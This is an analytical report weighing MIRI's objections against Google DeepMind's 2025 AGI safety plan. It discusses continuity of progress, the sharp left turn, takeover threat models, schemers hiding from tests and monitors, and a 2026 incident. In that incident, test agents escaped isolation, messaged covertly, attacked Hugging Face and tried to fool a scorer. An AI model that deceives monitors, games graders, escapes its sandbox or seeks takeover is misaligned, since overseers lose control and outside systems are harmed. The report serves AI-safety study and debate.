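# MIRI's objections to Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

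## DeepMind's plan, MIRI's position and what each counts as adequate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is trying to build it, and in April 2025 published a long technical paper on how it hopes to do so safely, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). The paper describes methods for preventing the worst harms from AGI and the assumptions on which those methods depend. Its thirty authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

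The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was worrying about the same danger before DeepMind existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, who began leading it in 2015, hold that plans of this kind cannot work for AI much smarter than people, and that nobody should build such AI until a better plan exists. No one at MIRI appears to have published a reply to the DeepMind paper. This report therefore infers their objections from what they have written about similar plans, though some of that writing concerns people who later co-wrote the paper.

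Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They define "knowingly" broadly, so that it includes a system whose training has left it with an instinctive bias or an honest belief that some harmful act is good. By "severe harm" they mean incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, including extinction, and they leave it to society to decide the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans in practically every mental ability.

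### The plan and its limits

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AGI by who or what is at fault. In misuse, a person uses the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee, and structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. MIRI objects to plans for dealing with misalignment, against which DeepMind has two lines of defence.

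The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. This requires telling good outputs from bad ones, which becomes hard once the model knows more than the people checking it. Few people, for example, could grade the moves of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The proposed remedy is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI outputs they could not judge unaided. In one form, called debate, two AI systems show a judge the flaws in each other's answers. Developers then train the model on the resulting judgments. Because the model may still behave badly in situations unlike any in its training, they add robust training, in which they widen the range of training situations and look for those where the model fails.

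The second line of defence is for cases where the first fails. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider. They restrict what it can reach, log what it does and have other AI systems monitor everything, using more compute on whatever looks suspicious. To justify relying on a system, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The easiest safety case to make is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues think this argument fits current models but "may stop applying soon".

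Five assumptions hold the plan up:

- The present way of building AI, which applies ever more computation and data to learning and search, will continue for the foreseeable future.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people.
- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI that does AI research could start a feedback loop and speed progress up drastically.
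- General AI capability will make no large jumps relative to its inputs (computation, data, research effort), however fast it moves in calendar time. The authors call this approximate continuity.

Shah and colleagues plan for what they call Exceptional AGI, which is AI that does at least as well as 99 out of 100 skilled adults at many kinds of work that need no body. The category covers AI agents, AI that does research much as human researchers do, and AI that uses some concepts unaided humans do not easily understand. They think overseers can cope with systems moderately stronger than themselves. They set aside goal drift, which is a change in an AI's goals caused by its own learning or reasoning while in use. They also set aside AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They defer the novel risks of superintelligence and concede that it would have capabilities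 their approach does not address. When superintelligence is near, they expect to rely on bootstrapping, which means using an AI system believed to be aligned to help align its more capable successor.

The paper also leaves out governance, although it calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. It describes its approach as a research agenda with many open problems, and recommends that others invest in research that may take longer to produce results, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents in which MIRI long specialised.

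Shah and colleagues defer so much because of what they call an evidence dilemma. With most technologies, a developer can release a product in stages, observe the harm and then fix it. Developers can't rely on this when the harm could be severe. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to show by theory, in advance, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But precautions taken early rest on poor evidence and may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, and mitigations are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous capability arises. So they address the risks they can foresee from likely improvements and leave the rest until they have more evidence, trusting that continuity and faster safety research will give them time.

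### MIRI's standard

MIRI would apply the Manhattan Project's rule to superintelligence itself. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They liken the state of the field to alchemy, and regard the companies' proposals, such as making an AI that cares about truth or having AI solve the alignment problem, as hopes with no engineering behind them. Put as premises and a conclusion, the charge runs roughly like this:

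1. AI will not stop at human level, and AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and, with present methods, very likely to pursue the wrong ones.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its makers would get no second attempt.
4. A plan is therefore adequate only if it gives strong reason to expect success with superintelligence the first time.
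5. No company has such a plan.
6. So no company should build superintelligence, and since one company's abstention would not stop the others, governments should halt its development internationally.

Two of MIRI's terms relate to the third premise. The first critical try is the first run of an AI that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, at which point nobody could correct an alignment failure. In the book, Before is the period when a misaligned AI could not succeed in killing everyone, and After is the period when it could.

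Shah and colleagues at DeepMind accept much of this argument. The first premise is close to their own assumption that AI progress will not stop at human level, and they nearly concede the fifth by leaving superintelligence to a later plan. They disagree with MIRI most clearly on the fourth. They consider a plan adequate if it holds for the next several increases in scale, provided there is time to write the next plan before anyone needs it. The deferral is sensible by that standard, but by MIRI's, the deferred part is the only one that matters.

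Soares had used much the same measure in a July 2022 post on how various research plans miss the hard bits of alignment. He asked whether each plan would survive a sharp left turn, his name for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely while its alignment does not. He thought most of them did not address it. The post includes imaginary dialogues with the plans' proponents. One is with Neel Nanda, later an author of the DeepMind paper, about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Soares endorsed that work but thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on an AI's difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design happened to make it easy to aim, and the tools gave a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubted all three. In another dialogue, a character with intuitions like those of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah proposes to train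 the AI with an eye to the known problems and "hope for the best". Soares said this character was something of a straw man and apologised for any misrepresentation, so the exchange is poor evidence of Shah's views, though it is good evidence of Soares's standard.

Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". Near the end of the post, he also says that he does not expect researchers to get much more advance evidence than they already have. This is more awkward for DeepMind, because if he is right, deferring a risk until the evidence improves gains very little. But the test presupposes the sharp left turn, so a researcher who thinks that turn unlikely has not missed the hard part of the problem by working on something else.

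Two considerations in the DeepMind paper count against MIRI's conclusion. The first is that not building AGI would mean giving up its benefits. Shah and colleagues expect AGI to raise living standards across the world and speed up science, and they warn that regulating a new technology prematurely can destroy benefits without a comparable reduction in harm. Each year of delay is a real loss to someone who thinks extinction improbable, but anyone who expects extinction will think the benefits lost either way. The second consideration is that restraint by one developer may accomplish little if an incautious rival races ahead. This is a reason for a company not to stop alone, but not an objection to an international halt, which would bind the rival too. If governments could enforce such a halt, the risk from rivals would be a reason to support it.

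### The exchange of 2022

DeepMind researchers have directly answered MIRI's arguments once before. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published that August, reports how eight members of the team rated each item on his list. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

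The eight largely accepted the list's claims that AI will not be limited to human-level ability, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on a goal does not ensure that the system adopts it. They also accepted that corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, runs counter to reasoning that aims only at outcomes.

The DeepMind team disagreed most with Yudkowsky's strategic claims. He had written that someone must use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building a lethal AGI. The team thought that the dangerous period does need to end, but rejected the idea that a few people should end it with a single unilateral act. They also rejected his claim that surviving worlds would already have a plan by now, because the kind of plan they took him to mean did not seem necessary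 for survival. The same disagreement reappeared three years later in the dispute over the fourth premise. The team was split on several technical claims, including whether capabilities generalise further than alignment and whether some problems appear only above a threshold of intelligence.

The survey covered only eight people, who spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind. The team also noted that respondents often agreed with a claim as stated but not with its implications for risk, and the ratings don't clearly separate the two. In a later review, Krakovna expected the spread of opinion to be similar or to have shifted somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey.

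The two sides have partly changed places on whether the world could halt AGI development. Yudkowsky's list included the claim that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, and Soares wrote the same summer that global coordination on AI could not be done, though he would welcome attempts to prove him wrong. The DeepMind team was divided, and those who commented were mostly unsure, with some hope for cooperation between Western laboratories. MIRI has since made a halt its main demand, possibly because it has given up on the technical plans rather than because it has become more hopeful about governments.

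### DeepMind since the paper

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author and DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, gave his view in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to spend a career on, but sees "no particularly compelling argument" that it happens by default. Developers were then using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on tasks of a week at most, so he expected models to learn to grab short-term reward before they learned to pursue ambitious long-term goals. Shah therefore rejects MIRI's second premise in the strong form MIRI gives it, but his argument depends partly on the length of training tasks, which could grow.

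Shah also told Wiblin that he distrusts firm safety commitments and values a plan that can change, because the field's advice can reverse. Two or three years earlier, people in the field had liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with it. Now the prevailing view is nearly the opposite, partly because a misaligned model could study the safeguards to evade them. MIRI could use the same example to argue that a field that reverses its advice within three years seems unready for a problem it must solve the first time.

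In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, replied that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His words do not commit DeepMind, because he no longer ran it by then. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) had reported his departure from the post in August. A slowdown would give a plan like DeepMind's more time to work, but MIRI asks for more than a slowdown.

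### Critics of the paper itself

Direct criticism of the paper came from outside MIRI. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed". The most detailed response is by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of MIRI's worries but does not speak for it. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025) he praised DeepMind for publishing its plan and stating its assumptions, most of which he accepted. He objected to putting off work on foreseeable risks, because a risk that everyone sees coming can still arrive very fast. He also thought that a developer who solved both misuse and misalignment would still be on course to lose, though in a much better position.

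Approximate continuity alarmed Mowshowitz most, and he called it "scary as all hell". He was content for DeepMind to plan mainly for gradual progress, but he wanted a second plan ready in case an experiment produces a sudden large jump. That plan would have to specify who may raise the alarm and what happens once they do.

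## Whether gradual progress protects the plan from a sharp left turn

DeepMind can leave superintelligence for a later plan only if its researchers will see it coming. They expect to because they assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI capability makes no large jumps relative to its inputs. If that holds, developers can test each model and fix the safety methods that fail before building a much stronger one. They can also extend current trends a little way to see which dangers to prepare for. Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

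The assumption allows surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable expense. A sudden gain should also be confined to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses usually still limit what it can do in the real world.

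Progress would still count as continuous if research effort doubled in a month and capability rose in proportion. But Shah and colleagues add in a footnote that a drastic enough acceleration relative to the inputs would count as a jump.

### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims, using evidence available in early 2025. The first comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough on one tends to leave the others as bottlenecks. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps in past technologies and found several that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But finding them took an extensive search, and Grace concluded that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely.

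The second claim is that AI's general capability has not jumped so far. Owen (2024) could predict total scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold rise in training compute. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point, using 20 times less compute than the model they were predicting. Owen's 20-point margin is wide enough, though, that it could separate a model that often fails from one that usually succeeds.

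Performance on single skills is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues claim that dramatic leaps are rare there too. Most reported jumps are no larger than 50 points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The leaps they describe followed increases in training compute of about tenfold or more, which are unusual between one model and the next. Other researchers attribute many apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides partial progress. Shah and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because users care whether a program works, not whether it nearly works, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has happened.

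Google DeepMind's last claim is that no specific argument for a future jump is convincing. The argument it finds most compelling is that many new abilities might appear "all at once" when AI reaches a certain level of coherent reasoning. DeepMind expects such thresholds to have little effect, because other technologies have them too and still rarely improve in jumps, though it admits that no theory rules jumps out. However, the history of other technologies is weak evidence about a threshold specific to reasoning.

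Yudkowsky had long argued that AI could progress very rapidly. In 2008 he named five possible causes: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. In 2013 he argued that an AI could get compounding returns from using its thinking to improve its thinking. Shah and colleagues expect all five causes to matter and agree that cycles and recursion could drastically speed up progress. They deny only that capability would jump relative to inputs. The two sides therefore disagree less about how fast AI might improve than about whether people could keep up.

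### How fast smooth progress could be

To show how AI research could feed on itself, Shah and colleagues borrow a model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research put into it and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research input is then c × A, and the equation becomes:

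growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that efficiency stands in for capability and that λ exceeds β by exactly 1. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and the second takes six, the next eight take less than six months in total and raise capability from four times its starting level to about a thousand times.

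Nobody knows whether r exceeds 1 for AI research. The best data come from computer chess, for which Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold. In other fields, including computer vision, their median estimates were above 1, but not statistically significantly. The model overestimates growth because it omits the experiments that research needs, and underestimates it because it holds the stock of computers fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that they should prepare for it.

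Progress this fast would not break DeepMind's assumption that capability rises gradually relative to research effort, because the two rise together in this model. DeepMind also expects AI to speed up safety research, which shares tasks with capabilities research, such as running experiments and building datasets. A sudden gain would therefore look much less sudden when measured against the labour spent preparing for it. But this helps only if people can trust the AI that does the safety work, and only with work that AI can speed up. A government deciding whether to halt a project would still have less than six months to act during those eight doublings.

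### Soares's argument

The sharp left turn is a claim that alignment fails to keep pace with capability, so it doesn't depend on speed alone. The argument that Soares made for it in 2022 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point an AI starts to work well in domains far beyond its training, including some that let it reshape the world.
2. Its alignment does not extend to those domains, so methods that worked on earlier versions stop working.
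3. People cannot correct it in time.
4. An AI that had seemed aligned therefore becomes both very capable and misaligned.

The main support is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes. It produced brains that could cope with life on the savannah and could later build rockets. It also produced hunger and lust rather than a desire to pass on genes. Those drives had served the same end well enough, but once people understood reproduction, they invented contraception. Human capabilities extended far beyond the conditions that shaped them, but human "alignment" with natural selection did not. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the same of AI in his 2022 list. A system with false beliefs makes mistakes that reveal them, but nothing in the world corrects a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

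DeepMind researchers examined the argument that August. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated its main claims from optional ones that would make the risk greater. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna. Varma, too, later co-wrote the DeepMind plan.) They counted a sudden change among the optional claims, and so only part of the argument conflicts with approximate continuity:

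| Claim | Does it need a jump relative to inputs? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities extend to many new domains | No |
| They do so in all domains at the same time (optional) | No |
| They do so abruptly (optional) | Yes |
| Earlier alignment methods stop working | No, a new way of learning could be enough |
| People do not notice in time | No, speed in calendar time could be enough |
| People notice but cannot find a remedy in time | No |

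A model could become more general over a dozen releases, in full view of its developers, and they could still lack a way to align it. Gradual progress would give them warnings, but these would help only if the developers could act on them. Even if progress is smooth, AI must at some point cross from Before, when it is too weak to kill everyone, to After, when it could.

Vika and colleagues also proposed ways the change could be abrupt. Many of a system's skills might improve steadily while one missing skill holds them all back. When that skill arrives, the rest become useful together. For instance, a model might come to understand that it is an AI in training and start to plan with that knowledge. This is much like the threshold effect that Shah and colleagues found most compelling three years later. Or a system might find a way of learning that outpaces its training, as human culture outpaced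 genetic evolution, perhaps just by writing notes to itself.

In a later comment on the post, one of its authors doubted the strongest version of the claim about alignment methods. A method could fail in an ordinary way without being fundamentally unsuited to more capable systems. For example, a tool for inspecting a model could miss its deceptive reasoning. DeepMind's approach of testing and repairing has a better chance against such failures.

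The evolutionary analogy has weaknesses too. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that evolution had an enormous amount of wasted learning to recover, because each generation of early humans lost most of what it learned at death until culture let people pass it on. AI training is more like one continuous lifetime, so it has no comparable waste to recover. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also thinks that human evolution is not a great analogy for AGI, but gives a central place to autonomous learning, which includes the human ability to judge whether ideas are coherent. Pope's objection is strong against the idea that an AI will leap during ordinary training, but weaker if the AI keeps learning by itself afterwards.

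### Goal drift

DeepMind's plan is meant to deal with a model that turns out to pursue a different goal in unfamiliar situations, which is part of what Soares fears. But it leaves out goal drift. Shah and colleagues describe how goals could drift while the AI is in use. A model reasons at length and arrives at better concepts, and its goals no longer make sense in terms of them. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. The model's safety training might then no longer hold. This is close to the learning outside training that Vika and colleagues proposed as a cause of the sharp left turn, so the plan defers one of the most likely routes to it.

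Shah and colleagues had three reasons for the deferral, and all three have weakened. One was their belief that models' reasoning during use was far less powerful than an ontological crisis would require. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI was reporting by November 2026 that one of its models had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model can prove theorems without rethinking its goals, but its reasoning is no longer weak.

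They also expected AI to lag behind people for a long time at learning new skills from a few examples, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. This was already doubtful when they published, because in December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the original puzzles, using a great deal of computation. However, solving short puzzles doesn't show that an AI can learn on the job for months.

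Shah and colleagues' remaining reason is that much stronger reasoning might need a new architecture. They inferred this from the design of language models, which process many words in parallel. This makes training fast but limits how well the models can reason in sequence. However, the limit applies most directly to a single pass through the network. A model that writes down its intermediate steps and reads them back, as reasoning models do, can carry out much longer chains of reasoning.

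None of this is evidence that an AI's goals have drifted. But Shah and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring how well AI learns while in use, to notice when the risk became more plausible. By that standard, the decision to defer addressing the risk is due for review.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI released data in November 2026 that seem at first to contradict approximate continuity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions.

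The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a sample of its own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted a trend to them. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

That is a sharp break in calendar time, but METR's graph plots loss against release dates, not inputs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that the inputs explain the break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had available. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the assumption holds, but in a form less useful for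 safety, because a laboratory may know how much research and computing power it has yet to use, while outsiders see only a sudden improvement.

Research effort is also becoming harder to measure, because AI now does some of the research. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI has made researchers about two or four times as productive, and urges caution about both. If researchers can explain any sudden gain by supposing that AI contributed more effort than anyone had measured, no observation could count against approximate continuity. To test that assumption, they need an estimate of research effort that does not depend on the gains it is used to explain.

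Loss is an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the break may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having tested the models on a small amount of data.

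Broader measures show a gentler change. The best score on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speed-up came at about the time reasoning models appeared. The loss broke from its trend in 2026, but neither this index nor a second one did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use a longer output. Shah and colleagues' assumption is about general capability, so these indices are better evidence about it than the loss is, and they favour DeepMind's view.

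Yudkowsky, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, made a different objection to the OpenAI data, which was that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A smooth curve does little to help people prepare for a dangerous ability if nobody knows where on the curve it lies. Shah and colleagues had conceded something similar about benchmarks, and suggested releasing models in stages so that users would discover what the models can do. But their own evidence dilemma rules this out for abilities that could do severe harm.

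### A gradualist's alarm

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, has long argued that AI progress will be gradual. Shah and colleagues cite his 2018 review, which found the arguments for a sudden leap weak. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them.

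In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano puts the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. The fear is that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control. This requires no jump in capability relative to inputs, so a person can accept approximate continuity and still expect DeepMind's plan to run out of time.

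Christiano is far less certain of disaster than MIRI, and hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence as they build it. But Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Asked about the laboratories' work on better algorithms, Christiano said "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano wants the laboratories to wait until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

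## Whether tests on weaker AI can prepare for the first critical try

Shah and colleagues rely on repeated testing to expose flaws in their methods. They cannot let severe harm happen in order to learn from it, so they have to learn from weaker models or from situations where a failure does little damage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these lessons will apply to an AI that could kill everyone.

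### The argument from Before and After

Their book calls the gap between Before and After the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence. Engineers can test their ideas only Before, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try", in a passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote in order to dispute it. The book's online supplement gives the reasoning more fully. It runs roughly like this:

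1. Developers must align an AI Before, while they can still correct it.
2. The alignment must hold After, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.
3. After, the AI has a real opportunity to take over and recognises it. Before, it has none.
4. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has that opportunity, because a failed test would kill the testers.
5. Any inference from Before to After therefore depends on a theory of how an AI's mind works and changes, and nobody can check that theory in advance where it counts.
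6. Theories about complicated systems often fail on their first trial in a new environment, and AI researchers understand their systems unusually poorly.
7. So developers have no good reason to expect success on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. Someone might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army.

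They also consider whether developers could get around the problem by reading the AI's mind, or by feeding it false information so that it believes it could take over, and then watching what it does. But developers would need a theory of the AI's mind to know that the faked opportunity affected it the same way as a real one. If the AI then built a smarter successor, that system might work differently from the one they had studied.

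Yudkowsky and Soares think that a first try can sometimes succeed. Designers cannot test a space probe in the conditions it will meet, but some probes work anyway because their designers have robust tools and theories that predict well. The strength of the argument for AI depends on how good a theory the transition requires, and the comparison with probes does not show how good it must be.

Yudkowsky has added that gradual progress does not remove this problem. Developers can learn from failures early in a series of models, but a failure at the end kills them, however small the steps between models. Safety methods still have to carry over from models whose failures are survivable to models whose failures are fatal.

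### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If people then use the model a million times a day, the test results are still consistent with nearly a thousand failures a day. Developers can tolerate these failures and learn from them while they are small. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

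These figures hold only for situations like those in the tests. Suppose that, before testing, the developers think their model is 60% likely to be aligned, 30% likely to misbehave often enough for the tests to catch it, and 10% likely to behave well until it has a real chance to take over. If the model passes every test, they can rule out the second possibility. The probability that it is aligned then rises from 60% to 86%, and the probability that it is waiting for a chance to take over rises from 10% to 14%. More tests of the same kind would not change either figure, because the model would pass them in both cases.

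### The case for many tries

MIRI's critics think a model that waits to act is unlikely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave one of the fullest replies soon after the book appeared in 2025. He expects a long series of models, each with slightly more ability and autonomy than the last. In the dictator example, Bob would actually run a town and then a province before anyone gave him a country. If models were developing a tendency to pursue hidden goals, Barak would expect it to cause real harm, on a growing scale, well before any of them could kill everyone.

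To stay hidden, a model would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while it was still imperfect at everything else. It would also have to pass up smaller gains, such as control of a company, so that some later model could take over the world. Many copies of models from several competing companies would be running, and Barak thinks some of them would reveal their intentions. He also expects people to use AI to strengthen their defences as the risk grows.

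Barak does not think AI is safe by default. He thinks humanity will have many chances to get safety right and could waste them all. He also accepts that AI systems could cause human extinction if they ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once. So he disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether people would reach an After without warning.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar case. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but could not easily conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through the same middle range of power, where people can observe problems and correct them. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found faults and patched them. That record is good evidence that developers can fix the faults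 they observe, but MIRI worries most about faults that stay hidden.

Another critic questioned whether the difference between Before and After matters at all. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment is not in itself a reason to expect failure. The usual answer is that an AI with the wrong goals, unlike the machine, would have a reason to behave differently once it could win. This is a good answer, but it applies only to an AI that already has the wrong goals. The argument from Before and After therefore depends on MIRI's separate claim that present methods are very likely to produce such goals.

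### Reasons to expect no useful warning

Several people replied to Barak that a capable AI would have good reason not to cause the smaller harms he expects. If it could do moderate damage but could not yet take over, it would know that people would respond by shutting it down or watching it more closely.

One reply supposed that AI systems that scheme (pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals) learn to hide it reliably at capability level X but cannot take over until a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Schemers just below X would be hard to catch, so a method that seemed to cure them might only have made them better at hiding.

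Another reply gave the example of an AI whose chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it estimates that chance at 23%. Its capability rises smoothly, but it behaves well for 22 days and then abruptly tries to take over on day 23. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it tries on day 18. The company would get its warning, but at an 18% risk of losing control, and it would still need a remedy that worked after day 23.

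Even when failures are visible, developers may remove the symptom and leave the cause. If they train a model not to do whatever their tests detect, they will see less misbehaviour whether the model has improved or has only learned what the testers look for. Shah and colleagues recognise a form of this danger when they warn that developers may want to avoid training a model against its own monitor, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

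The danger would not end with one success, since each more powerful AI that followed would be another critical try. If each try had an independent 95% chance of going well, all of the first ten would go well only about 60% of the time. Developers might improve their odds between tries, but they could not recover from a single failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. A team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant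 the team's findings were. Staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but joined anyway.

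OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs, tightened the isolation of its tests and used more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. At a US Senate hearing in September, METR's president described the incident and similar patterns across the industry (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

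Much of this fits Barak's prediction. The agents' misbehaviour fell far short of catastrophe, and they often wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI looked back through the training data and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Barak expected this sort of growing, measurable tendency, and the company did hold back some of its work in response.

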